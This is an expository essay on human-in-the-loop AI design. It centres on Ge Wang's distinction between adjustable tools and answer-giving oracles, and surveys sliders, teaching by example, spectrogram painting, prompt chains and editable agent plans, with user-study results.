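# Human-in-the-loop design for interactive AI: tools that users can adjust and learn, compared with systems that only give answers

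## What separates a tool from an oracle?

In a human-in-the-loop AI system, a person contributes at chosen points while an automated process runs. Her input may be required, as when a bank's software holds a payment until a clerk approves it, or optional, as when a photo program applies a filter and lets her weaken it. The alternative is a system that takes a request, works out of sight and returns a finished answer.

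In *Humans in the Loop* (2019), an essay for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Ge Wang argues for involving people in AI systems. Wang, who teaches music and computer science at Stanford, calls the closed kind of system a "Big Red Button". The user presses it and gets the right answer without seeing the process behind it. He also calls such systems oracles and contrasts them with tools, which people can adjust, try out and get better at using.

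The essay describes an AI system, proposed by one of Wang's students, that rewrites legal documents in ordinary language. Suppose a tenant wants to understand a twelve-page lease before she signs it. As an oracle, the system takes the lease and returns two pages of plain English, which may be very good. But if the paragraph on repairs reads oddly, she can only resubmit the lease with a different request or wait for someone to rebuild the system. This is the first of three shortcomings Wang finds in Big Red Buttons. The second is that they give users little control. The tenant may want the deposit rules kept close to the original wording because she expects a dispute about them, but the system has no setting for that. The third is that they disregard the value people place on doing a thing themselves. This hardly applies to the lease, since few people read leases for pleasure. Wang has cooking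 and music in mind, and he grants that in manufacturing, clerical work or driving people care mostly about cost, speed and safety.

The student's design also had a slider for the "level of jargon-ness", which ran from the original text to a very colloquial version. The tenant can read that she gets her deposit back unless she breaks something, then move the slider and see the sentence change to one about "reasonable deductions" and "fair wear and tear". She learns that ordinary wear does not count against her, which the colloquial version left out, and she will recognise the phrase in her next lease.

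The slider gives her control, but it does not explain why the system chose those plain words for that clause. She catches the omission only because the original text is at the far end of the scale. Wang's idea of an oracle combines two properties, hidden reasons and missing controls, but a system can have either without the other. A program could justify every sentence of its summary without letting the user change any of them. Chatbots have also made the distinction less clear since 2019. A tenant can now paste her lease into one and ask for the deposit clause again, closer to the original, so the complaint about having to start over is somewhat weaker. Wang's criticism has not softened much. In *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* (2025), he still objects to music generators that work from a typed description, because they skip the process of making music.

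### Wang's principles

Wang's central proposal in the essay is to treat automation as "the selective inclusion of human participation", whereas engineers usually think of it as taking people out of a task. This changes the designer's job from building a smarter system to deciding where a person's involvement would be useful or meaningful. He offers three principles for making that decision.

The first is to value human agency, by which he means designing systems that draw on people's preferences, taste and judgement. User agency in this sense is how far a person's own aims determine what happens. The lease has no single correct reading level, because a tenant who must sign tomorrow and a tenant preparing for court want different versions of it, and only the tenant knows which version is needed.

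The second is "Granularity is a virtue." Granularity is how finely a design divides a task into parts that a user can see, change or approve. One slider for the whole lease is fairly coarse. A designer could give each clause its own slider, or add a checkpoint, where the system lists the clauses it found ambiguous and stops until the tenant has looked at them.

Wang's third principle, that interfaces should extend people, is where he distinguishes tools from oracles. The word "learn" matters in this principle because a tool, in his sense, takes effort at the start. He has since emphasized this, saying in an interview for Feng's *Counterpoints* (2026), a Stanford Daily column, that a good tool takes time, practice and patience to use. That fits a musical instrument better than a lease reader, which most people would use twice a decade. Wang seems aware that the principles will not matter equally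 in every case, because his fourth and last, taken from his book *Artful Design*, is that designers must find the balance between automation and human interaction for each new situation.

AI safety researchers use "oracle" in a different sense. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, a restriction meant to make a very capable system less dangerous. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still uses the word that way. An Oracle AI could explain itself at length and accept any number of corrections, which would make it a tool by Wang's standard.

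### Where the idea came from

J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) rests partly on a log that Licklider, a psychologist, kept of his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of the time he counted as thinking was spent preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting six experiments on the intelligibility of speech to a common scale, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that the log covered only one person, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

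Licklider distinguished this from the large military and industrial systems of his day, which he called "semi-automatic". Their designers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left human operators to do whatever the machine could not. The people in such a system, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped". He therefore did not think it was enough to include a person somewhere in the process. The designer also had to give her the judgement, rather than only the tasks that could not be automated. He also conceded more to full automation than Wang does. He thought machines might well outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and that the partnership would fill an interim that could last ten years or five hundred.

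Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, is a clear forerunner of two of Wang's principles. Engelbart imagined an architect at a three-foot screen, working with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect enters a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch walls, looks at the result, shifts the building five feet, and looks again. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it never hands over a finished building.

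The story reflects Engelbart's view that the human mind neither learns nor acts by large leaps, so the purpose of tools, language and method is to break a large problem into steps small enough for a person to take. This view gives a reason for granularity that Wang's essay does not. Engelbart also counted training as a component of the system, as important as the equipment. He aimed to improve the whole system of a trained person with her machines and methods, and a machine that nobody had learned to use was only part of it.

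For decades, specialists rather than users adjusted machine learning systems. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes specialists who were grouping protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists would run the program and call a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists would then adjust the settings and prepare the next meeting. Eventually they wrote new algorithms so that the biochemists could try many groupings in one sitting.

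Researchers call this faster style interactive machine learning. Amershi and colleagues define it as learning in which the model changes immediately after each input, in one particular respect, and by a small amount. A person with no training in statistics can then see what her last action did and choose the next one accordingly. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) introduced the term to researchers in human-computer interaction, along with a program called Crayons. The user paints a few strokes on a picture to mark, say, a hand and its background. The program sorts every pixel into one or the other and shows the result, and the user paints again where it went wrong, typically along the edges of the fingers. Speed was essential to this process, so Fails and Olsen modified standard learning algorithms, as they report in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*.

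Machine learning also uses "oracle" for a person who supplies a label whenever the program requests one, but the people in these studies did more than supply data. *Power to the People*, which has a section headed "Users Are People, Not Oracles", recounts an experiment in which a robot learned faster when it chose its own questions. Its human teachers found the stream of questions annoying, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching. People also learned from the systems they trained. Students who trained the Wekinator, a program for making musical instruments out of gestures, learned to give it cleaner examples, and a professional cellist discovered from its responses that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

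### Two arrangements under one name

Engineers now use "human in the loop" for two arrangements that differ in who decides. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, a video service's software chooses what to show. A person can flag an unsuitable video, and the software takes the correction into account but continues to make the choices. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a painful knee, and an AI system warns her that the patient has diabetes. She may change the prescription or keep it because the pain has to come first, and she would still be treating the patient without the AI.

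Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the video service and call the physician's case "AI-in-the-loop". They draw the distinction because it changes how one should evaluate a system. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of software that makes the decisions. The physician's system should be judged by whether patients do better, which depends on how she interprets a warning as well as on whether the warning was right. They add that both arrangements usually exist within one field, as in medicine, where checking for known drug interactions is well enough defined to automate but general diagnosis is not.

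The student's slider example clearly belongs with the physician example. By 2022, Wang's own institute, Stanford HAI, had grown uneasy with his phrase "human in the loop". *AI in the Loop* (2022) complained that practitioners used it for models that run with minimal human influence, and the institute's faculty proposed "AI in the loop" instead. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* defines the original term broadly enough to cover either arrangement, since a person may guide the system, correct its errors or make the final decisions.

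Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead classify a person's role by whether the process can produce an output without her. If it cannot, she is a "gate", and they call her a human in the loop. If the process runs by default and she can stop or alter it, she is a "switch", and they call her a human on the loop. A system that acts only after she approves has a gate, and one that acts unless she objects within ten seconds has a switch, though the two screens might look almost the same. This test is cleaner than asking who is in charge, but it nearly reverses the labels of Natarajan and colleagues. The physician, whose prescription is required, is now in the loop, and the person who flags videos is on it.

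A gate does not guarantee influence either, and influence is what matters for Wang's purposes. Baum and Laux note that a compulsory signature counts as a gate even when it has become routine. If the lease program opens at a middling level of jargon and leaves the slider optional, the tenant is only a switch, but she has far more say over what she reads than an official who signs two hundred forms a day has over what is in them.

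AI agents, which use other software to carry out many-step tasks by themselves, have made the confusion a more serious problem. An agent might read the lease, write to the landlord for better terms, and stop for the tenant's approval only before signing. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes how authority moves from people to agents as agents gain the ability to act. At first a person decides throughout with the AI's help, but later people step in only when a case is risky or uncertain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three older roles in the person who remains. This person must prevent harm, like an airline pilot, and authorise consequential actions, like an officer in charge of an autonomous weapon, and may also be producing material for further training,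 like a data labeller. The same person is also the customer, trying to get something done.

### Which of Wang's claims can be tested?

Wang supports his case mostly with examples, but several of his claims are predictions that experiments could test. He expects systems with points of interaction to be more transparent, because a designer has to make each step clear before a user can take the next one. Researchers could test this on the lease by deleting an exception from the plain version of the repairs clause and counting how many readers notice with and without the slider.

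He also argues that a hybrid can do no worse than full automation, since the user is free to defer to the machine, and that the right participation can make it better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call synergy. To test this, they need to score the person, the AI, and the pair on the same task. Wang also argues that human guidance reduces the need for a perfect algorithm, because the automated part only has to make progress until the next interaction. That may have been truer of the simple models he had in mind than of current ones, and researchers could check by repeating the same three measurements as models improve.

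One can also measure whether human judgement affects the result. If two tenants with different needs end up with the same text, the slider has given them little control over it.

The claim about learning could mean that a person gets better at a task when using the tool, or that she gets better at the task itself and could, for example, read a lease with the program switched off. Engelbart's unit of measurement is the trained person plus equipment, which captures only the first kind of gain, while Wang appears to want both.

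Surveys can record who enjoys a process, but experiments cannot settle whether it is worth going through for its own sake. The principle that every situation has its own balance is also hard to test, because a defender can always blame a hybrid's failure on the designer for striking the wrong balance. Wang's narrower claim in the essay, that ideal solutions "often" lie between full automation and none, is easier to refute. It would be wrong if the best amount of human participation for most tasks turned out to be none.

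## How can users adjust what an AI produces?

Wang's jargon slider gives the tenant one number to change. Other systems let a person demonstrate what she wants, mark the part that needs work, or describe the change in words. These methods act on different parts of a system, and a change that is easy to express with one may be impossible with another.

### Sliders

Wang based his complaint about missing controls on neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting. In his essay for Stanford HAI, he shows a photograph of a cat repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and asks what a user could do if she wanted only some of that style, or a mixture of several.

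The algorithm had a control for the amount of style from the start. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, begin with an image of random noise and change it little by little to reduce a single number, the loss:

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss

Both terms are calculated using a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. Each layer of the network applies a set of filters to the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The content loss adds up the squared differences between the new image's responses and the photograph's in one of the higher layers, where responses depend more on which objects are present and how they are arranged than on exact pixels. To measure style without regard to position, the algorithm takes every pair of filters in a layer, multiplies their responses at each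 point and adds up the products. The resulting table shows which features tend to appear together anywhere in the picture, and the style loss measures how far the new image's tables differ from the painting's across five layers.

Multiplying α and β by the same factor leaves the best image unchanged, so only their ratio matters. Gatys and colleagues set the ratio at 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 10,000 for their pictures in the styles of Van Gogh, Munch and others. They also printed a grid of versions after a Kandinsky at several ratios. As the emphasis shifts from style to content, the photograph goes from almost invisible to clear but only faintly like the Kandinsky. They wrote that one can "smoothly regulate" the balance, four years before Wang asked for a way to do it. A program that takes a photograph and a painting and returns a picture still uses a ratio, but its developer has chosen it and doesn't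 show it to users. Speed may have been one reason, since the original method has to rerun the optimisation for every new ratio.

Wang had also wished for mixtures, and by then a method existed for making them. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (Gatys, Ecker and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that lets the user draw a mask dividing both pictures into regions such as sky and ground. The program then computes separate style tables for each region, so that clouds no longer take on the texture of a field. The user can combine the sky of one painting with the ground of another, or the fine brushstrokes of one with the large shapes of another. She can also keep the photograph's colours by transferring only the pattern of light and dark.

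Gatys and colleagues chose region, colour and scale because people describe paintings in those terms. A developer could attach sliders to many other numbers in the style tables, but Gatys and colleagues warn that these interact in such complicated ways that it is difficult to predict how changing them will affect the picture. A useful slider must therefore control a quantity that affects the output and means something to the person moving it. The style ratio meets both conditions. "Jargon-ness" means something to a tenant, but no single number inside a language model obviously corresponds to it, so the student's developer would have had to construct the scale.

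Even a good slider controls only the strength of an effect. Another of Wang's pictures combines a holiday snapshot of a smiling couple with Munch's *The Scream*, placing them in front of what looks like a river of lava. A lower style setting would make the lava fainter and a mask would keep it off their faces, but they would be smiling in every version. The lease slider, which applies one setting to the whole document, has a similar limit.

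Adding more sliders quickly increases the number of images a user can produce. Ten sliders with ten positions each allow ten billion. *GANSlider* (2022) studied how people handle this by having them reproduce a target picture with a slider-controlled image generator. Participants mostly worked through the sliders one after another, so each extra slider added a roughly constant amount of work, even though it multiplied the number of possible images. When the sliders also showed previews of their effects, people were more selective about which ones they moved. These results are fairly encouraging, but participants could check each slider against the target picture, which someone who is still deciding what she wants cannot do.

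### Teaching by example

Some adjustments have no convenient name. The maker of an electronic instrument has to decide how a player's movements will control the sound. Fiebrink's *Interactive Machine Learning for Music* calls this rule a mapping. To program a mapping, the maker has to state in numbers how far the pitch should rise when the hand moves up and tilts at the same time. Fiebrink argues that data suit this kind of bodily knowledge better than mathematics or code, because a player can show what she means.

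The Wekinator, the instrument-making program whose users learned to give it cleaner examples, works this way. *A Meta-Instrument for Interactive, On-the-Fly Machine Learning* (Fiebrink, Trueman and Cook, 2009) describes a cycle of giving examples, training, evaluating and modifying, all in real time inside one program. Suppose a musician wants to control a synthesiser by moving her head in front of a webcam. She sets the synthesiser to a low hum, leans left and records for a moment. Then she sets it to a bright, high tone, leans right and records again. The program now has examples that pair her head positions with the synthesiser settings she wanted for them. When she starts the training, the program adjusts the connection weights of a small neural network until the recorded positions produce roughly the recorded settings.

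She then plays, and as she moves from left to right, the network produces sounds for the positions in between, which she did not specify. If the sound in the middle is harsh, she stops there, sets a gentler one, records it as another example and retrains the network.

The musician adjusts the Wekinator's output through her examples, much as a user of style transfer does through α and β, but her examples change the model itself. Wang points out that the Wekinator needed only a single-layer network because the person does the rest. A small network also trains quickly, and the musician needs that speed as much as the users of Crayons did.

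However, the musician can teach only what she can demonstrate. She would struggle to show by example that the volume must never pass a certain level, though one line of ordinary code could set that limit. She also has no direct way to find out why the middle position sounded harsh. She can add an example and listen, but she has to play the other positions to find out whether it spoiled any that used to work.

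### Marking the material

A user may want to change part of a finished recording. *ISSE* (Bryan, Mysore and Wang, 2014) presented an editor that separates a recording into its sources, such as the voice and the drums of a pop song. The program displays the sound as a spectrogram, a picture that shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and energy as brightness or colour. The user paints roughly over the areas where she thinks one source is prominent, then uses another colour for the other source. She uses more opaque paint where she is more certain. After the program separates the recording, she listens to both parts, paints over the mistakes and runs it again.

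*Interactive Sound Source Separation* (Bryan, 2014), the doctoral thesis behind the editor, explains what the paint does. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the spectrogram as a sum of components. Each component is a fixed spectrum multiplied by a curve that shows when it sounds and how strongly. One component might match a drum hit and another a sung vowel. The program could isolate the voice by adding up its components and filtering out everything else, but the factorisation doesn't identify which components belong to the voice. Engineers usually supply this information by training the program on recordings of each source in isolation, which the owner of a finished pop song rarely has.

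To find the components, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first calculates, at every point of the spectrogram, what share of the energy each component accounts for. It then uses those shares to re-estimate all the spectra and curves. Bryan adds the user's paint to the calculation of the shares:

new share ∝ old share × exp(−λ)

Here λ is the penalty that the paint places on a source at that point, and the program rescales the shares to add up to one. Unpainted points have a penalty of zero and keep their shares. Suppose voice and drums each account for half the energy at some point, and the user's stroke gives the drums a penalty of 2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the drums' share falls to roughly 12 per cent after rescaling, and the voice's rises to 88. Stronger paint gives a larger penalty, but no finite penalty reduces a share to zero, which helps the method tolerate rough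 painting.

The re-estimation then spreads the effect, because a component that loses energy at the painted point changes its spectrum everywhere it occurs. In one of Bryan's tests, a telephone rang over someone speaking, and he painted one harmonic of one ring. The signal-to-distortion ratio, a standard measure of separation quality, rose from 6.5 to 28.4 decibels. A filter computed from the original separate recordings, an approximate upper limit, reached 30.7.

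Bryan then gave the program to ten people who had never used it. They watched a five-minute video and had ten minutes for each of five recordings, including a bass guitar with drums and a cough during an orchestral piece. In four of the five tasks, their average result was more than 5 decibels better than the same algorithm achieved without painting, and in two it was better by nearly 15 decibels or more. Bryan, who had spent hundreds of hours with the program, served as the expert for comparison and beat almost all of them, though a newcomer did better more than once.

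The participants were new to the program but experienced with sound. They came from the mailing list of Stanford's computer music centre and averaged about twelve years of musical training and four years' experience with spectrograms. Nearly all of them still said the hardest part was matching what they heard to what they saw. The comparison also favours the painted version, because the unpainted one had no information about the sources, and Bryan himself says nobody would use it in practice.

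Bryan had stronger evidence from a 2013 evaluation campaign, in which research groups submitted separations of professionally produced songs. Among fifteen algorithms, his had the best signal-to-distortion ratio in 16 of the 24 tasks he entered, and its average ratio was 2.6 decibels above the next best. This supports Wang's claim that the editor outperformed automatic systems of its day, but the results took a great deal of human work. For complicated recordings, Bryan often ran the separation hundreds or even thousands of times before he was satisfied.

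Painting lets users separate sounds in ways that a fixed separator cannot. A remixer who wants the bass and drums as one source can paint them in one colour, and nobody has to define "rhythm section" for the program in advance. But the program only divides up the energy already in the recording, so painting cannot recover a consonant that a cymbal drowned out.

Newer systems have added similar controls to more powerful models. Neural networks had become good at isolating singing, but none of the methods that used them let users improve the result, according to *Interactive Deep Singing-Voice Separation* (Nakano, Koyama and colleagues, 2020). The system in that paper lets users fine-tune the network to the song they are working on, so their corrections change the model, as in the Wekinator. *User-Guided Generative Source Separation* (2025) lets users mark an instrument on a spectrogram or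 imitate its sound. Imitation removes the step that Bryan's participants found hardest, which was finding the instrument on the spectrogram.

### Asking in words

A typed request is the most flexible of these controls. The tenant can ask to keep the deposit clause close to the original and simplify the rest, which she couldn't do with the slider or a paintbrush. In a chatbot, the model computes a new answer from her request and the rest of the conversation, without changing its weights. But words are an imprecise way to specify amounts, so "a little simpler" may produce a small change or a large one. The new version may also differ in places she was happy with.

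Users also often do not yet know what to ask for. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people commonly begin a task with a vague aim and clarify it as they work, while AI assistants treat the first request as a full statement of what the user wants. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, then falls asleep while it floods the room. For example, someone who asks for a draft essay may not have decided what it should argue, but the assistant returns a polished draft with an argument, a structure and a tone. The user may then spend extra time undoing decisions they never made or, worse, settle for an essay that does not serve them well.

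One account of why prompts are hard to write draws on psychology and research on human-computer interaction. People prefer quick actions with immediate results to slow planning. They also have a poor idea of what the system can do, so they may expect it to guess a goal they have not stated, or they may give a generic command when it could offer much more specific help. Some of what they want is also tacit. For example, someone who has not realised they are burnt out may ask for advice on being more productive. According to this account, a single empty text box makes all of these problems worse because it encourages people to make their complete request at once.

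Jo and colleagues think that much of the work on training assistants wrongly assumes that the user has a fixed aim, which the system only has to recover. They tested two such methods on writing, education and advice scenarios. CollabLLM, trained with whole conversations in mind, often produced finished work before the user had dealt with the main decisions. STaR-GATE, trained to ask clarifying questions, tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary ones.

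The argument is plausible, and it exposes a limit of the *GANSlider* experiment, in which the target never changed. But it comes from a position paper, whose examples illustrate the problem without measuring how often it occurs or how much it worsens people's final work. Jo and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that teaching users to write better prompts helps less when users don't know what help they need. Some object that a tool should behave the same way every time so that people can learn it. They reply that a system can adapt and still show users which stage it has inferred they are at and let them go back. They have less to say to the objection that people like quick answers and may resent being slowed down. They accept that usability and paternalism conflict here, and leave developers to decide when to slow people down.

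Designers have tried to build more definite controls on top of prompts. Jo and colleagues survey several of these attempts, including a 2023 project that maps prompts onto buttons and menus, and research from 2025 on showing people what a generative system will do before it acts. They also cover Creo (2026), an image program by De Simone and others, which replaces the single finished picture with a series of stages that the user can edit. Jo and colleagues credit this kind of design with increasing people's sense of agency.

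In the lease program, such a control might be a button marked "closer to the original". The tenant selects a clause and presses the button, and the program sends the model that clause with an instruction the developer has already written and tested. She can use the button again on the next clause or the next lease without finding the right words herself. The model still receives only words, so three presses may not change the text by three equal steps. Jo and colleagues mainly criticize these interfaces because each suits one kind of task and because researchers often evaluate them through interviews and observation with a few people. They would like interfaces that adapt to whatever the user is doing, which they describe as an open problem.

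### Steering compared with a plain generator

Researchers can test whether controls help by giving people the same model with and without them. Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020), in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, did this with a program that writes four-part harmony in the style of Bach. They first watched eleven novice composers use an ordinary version, in which a person writes some notes and the model fills in the rest. The novices found the result overwhelming. One wrote a dark, suspenseful motif and got back music that would suit an upscale restaurant. Another could hear that something was wrong but could not find the note responsible, and asked whether the program could harmonise one part instead of all of them.

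Louie and colleagues then built Cococo, in which the user works directly on the score. She can write or erase notes, choose which voices the model should fill and for which stretch of time, and pick from several alternatives. She also has a slider from "conventional" to "surprising", one from major to minor, and one that makes the new notes more or less like a passage she has selected. For the last two, the arithmetic closely resembles Bryan's:

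adjusted probability of a note ∝ model's probability × slider's probability

If a user asks the music program for a sadder sound, it finds the minor chord with the highest probability under the model at each moment and gives that chord's notes more weight. No note's probability drops to zero, so a note outside the chord can still appear if it fits the surrounding music very well. The "surprising" slider changes the temperature, which controls how strongly the output favours the most likely notes. Neither adjustment requires retraining the model.

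Twenty-one novices, who had all played an instrument at some time, each composed one piece with Cococo and one with a similar program that lacked the steering tools but still let them erase and refill a passage. On a scale of one to seven, they rated their control at 5.9 with the tools and 3.5 without, their ability to express their creative goals at 5.5 and 3.8, and their sense that the piece was their own at 5.2 and 3.8. They did not report significantly more effort with the tools, perhaps because it was also tiring to keep regenerating a passage to get a better one. Nobody but the composers judged the music, and people tend to accept an algorithm more readily when they have even slight control over it.

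Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) brought listeners into a follow-up study, *Expressive Communication*. They asked 26 people to write short piano pieces that expressed the picture and words on a card. With one interface, participants requested ten random phrases of about fifteen seconds and chose the best. With the other, they built the phrase from three five-second segments and could ask for each to be, for example, slower or lower. The researchers had generated a tree of a million possible phrases beforehand, and the controls filtered out those that did not fit, without altering the model.

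Twenty listeners then compared each pair of pieces without knowing which interface had produced which. On a scale from −2 to 2, they preferred the steered pieces by 0.31 on average for evoking the feeling on the card, and they also found them more musical. The composers felt a much bigger difference in the process, rating their control at 5.0 with steering and 2.6 without, on a different scale. Yet they saw no significant difference in how well their two pieces expressed the card. Steering gave the composers a strong feeling of control and modestly better results, but that feeling is a poor measure of how good the results were.

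The advantage also depended on the feeling. Steered pieces did better than the best of ten random phrases for fear and conflict, but not for sadness and curiosity. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency towards steady, coherent music, which meant that random samples already included good sad pieces but few frightening ones. One composer made a frightening piece by starting slowly, moving lower and into a different key, and speeding up at the end. The 26 pairs were spread over five cards, so each comparison rests on only about five pairs, and the pattern needs a larger test. If it holds, controls are most useful to people who want something the model rarely produces without steering.

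The same experiment complicates Jo and colleagues' argument about finished output. Some composers liked "ceding control and seeing where it takes me", and one said that a random phrase took the music in a direction they would not have thought of. A complete result can help people find out what they want, as long as they can reject it.

In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the plain interface and replaced a weaker music model with a stronger one. Listeners preferred the stronger model's pieces by 0.24 for evoking the feeling, similar to the gain from steering. The stronger model gave composers more good phrases, but they could still only choose among them, and their sense of control rose only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6.

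Newer studies have mostly addressed other questions. *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* had 98 novices assess two composition systems, Calliope and MMM-Cubase. They found both easy to control, and Calliope easier. The sample was much larger than in either of Louie's experiments, but because both systems are adjustable, comparing them cannot show how much the adjustments themselves contribute.

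### Settings that users cannot predict

A slider's label can lead users to expect effects that the slider doesn't reliably produce. Several people who used Cococo wanted to change the speed or density of the music but found no control for it, so they moved the slider towards "surprising" in the hope of shorter, livelier notes. This sometimes worked because the two are correlated, but the setting controls how far the model departs from its most likely choices. The similarity control also caused trouble, because the result was not always similar in the way the user intended. Some users gave up on the sliders and wrote a few rising notes themselves, hoping the model would continue the pattern.

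*DeformTune* (Xu and Bryan-Kinns, 2025) replaces numbers and labels with a soft surface that people press and bend to shape the music a model produces. Eleven adults without musical training tried it. They often could not tell which movement changed what, felt that the range of possible music was narrow, and wanted guidance throughout.

Users can work out some of this themselves if the system responds quickly. One person in the 2020 study pushed the similarity slider to its end and got four identical passages, then moved it back towards the middle and heard differences emerge. With the plain version, people found it harder to tell whether a bad result came from a limit of the model or from chance.

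## How should a task be divided between person and machine?

A music program with sliders gives the user one result to adjust, but an AI agent negotiating a lease produces several, each based on the one before: a set of comparable leases, a list of unusual clauses, a choice of which ones to contest, and a letter to the landlord. The agent's designer has to decide which of these the tenant sees and which she can change. If she sees only the letter, she can't tell whether the agent compared her flat with four-bedroom houses. If the agent stops after every search, it saves her little work. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) review 22 agent systems and describe this trade-off between showing too little detail for proper oversight and showing so much that it overwhelms the user.

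How finely a task is divided also determines how much a person loses by correcting the machine. If one step produces both the comparison and the choice of clauses, the tenant cannot replace a bad comparison without also losing choices she agreed with.

### Four stages of automation

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and one level higher it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it acts without taking any input from the person.

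In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They gave each stage its own level of automation.

For the lease, the tenant could let the program gather nearly all the information, since she would learn little from copying out rents. She might let it analyze the lease too, provided it shows each odd clause beside the usual wording. She would probably keep the decision, because only she knows whether she means to get a dog. The program could then draft the letter and send it once she approves. A letting agency with three hundred renewals a month might do nearly the reverse. A fixed rule would decide which clauses are negotiable and software would send the letters, while a clerk phoned tenants for missing information. Both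 arrangements might score about halfway on a single scale, even though they divide the work so differently.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation partly by how they affect the person, since automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone who only watches may lose track of the situation or stop checking. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be. For air traffic control, they accepted a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information. But they thought the computer should at most suggest a decision, except in low-risk cases.

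The stages are less separate than the scheme implies. If the program lists three unusual clauses and misses a fourth, the tenant still makes the decision, but the program's omission has partly determined it.

### Chains of prompts

A single request to a language model can run all four stages together, leaving no intermediate results to inspect. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) introduced a way to split the work into a chain of steps. Each step is a separate run of the same model, and its output becomes part of the prompt for the next. The paper's main example starts from blunt notes on a colleague's presentation, which had too much text, no clear structure and no engagement with the audience. Given one request for a friendly review with suggestions, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete advice on all three problems. In the chain, one run lists the problems,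 a separate run for each problem proposes remedies, and a last run combines everything into a paragraph.

The intermediate lists appear in text boxes. A user can delete a silly remedy before it reaches the paragraph, rewrite the instruction for one step, or rearrange the steps.

Twenty people at a large software company tried both a chain and a text box with a run button. Half wrote the review and half made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box, and the system's help in thinking through the task at 6.0 and 3.6. Two judges who did not know which interface produced which result preferred the chained one in 85 and 80 per cent of the pairs. The chain took 14.6 minutes on average and the text box 12.4, but the difference was not significant.

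People also reran the model without changing anything, hoping for a better result, more often with the text box (about half the time) than with the chain (36 per cent). Of the edits they did make, 77 per cent in the chain refined the model's output, compared with 41 per cent in the text box, where people more often discarded the output and tried again. One participant put every step of the chain into one long prompt in the text box, then became "very nervous to edit anything" because a change might affect the rest.

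The gain in quality should be discounted somewhat. The researchers had designed the chains, so participants received a good way of dividing the task as well as the chance to edit its parts. The model, Google's LaMDA, was also weak by current standards, and splitting the task made each step easier for it. A 2026 model can usually write such a review from one request. Even with a better model, though, it is still useful to be able to fix one part and keep the rest. Several participants valued this, and one liked that a good intermediate result "doesn't get lost" when the next step changes.

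### Plans that users can edit

The researchers wrote the steps of these chains in advance, whereas an agent writes its own plan for each request. Newer systems let the user edit that plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent inside a document editor for scientists. The user highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes a bulleted list of steps for answering it. She can reword, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to herself. After the agent searches for papers, she can remove irrelevant ones and add any it missed before the next step uses the list. She can run the steps one at a time, or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her.

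Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chatbot that had the same underlying agent and literature search tools. On a five-point scale, their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot, and nobody rated the chatbot higher. They found the two about equally easy to use and equally useful, with a median usefulness rating of 3.5 for each. They spent 15 per cent of the session in Cocoa working on the agent's outputs or doing steps themselves, compared with 3 per cent asking the chatbot for revisions. In Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 steps the agent proposed and reassigned 15.

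People therefore steered more but, unlike the users of AI Chains, did not judge the results more useful. This may be because the chatbot's agent could already use its tools in sequence, so the visible plan gave the researchers more control without helping the model much.

In 90-minute lab sessions, most participants assigned nearly every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it would do and one because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, developing arguments and working out what was new in an idea. One often took the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation and, they said, "I don't trust the agent". In interviews before Feng and colleagues built the system, one researcher had said of reading and tinkering that "the process is as helpful as the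 final result". Seven volunteers are few, but their behaviour suggests that a short lab session is a poor guide to how people want to divide work they care about.

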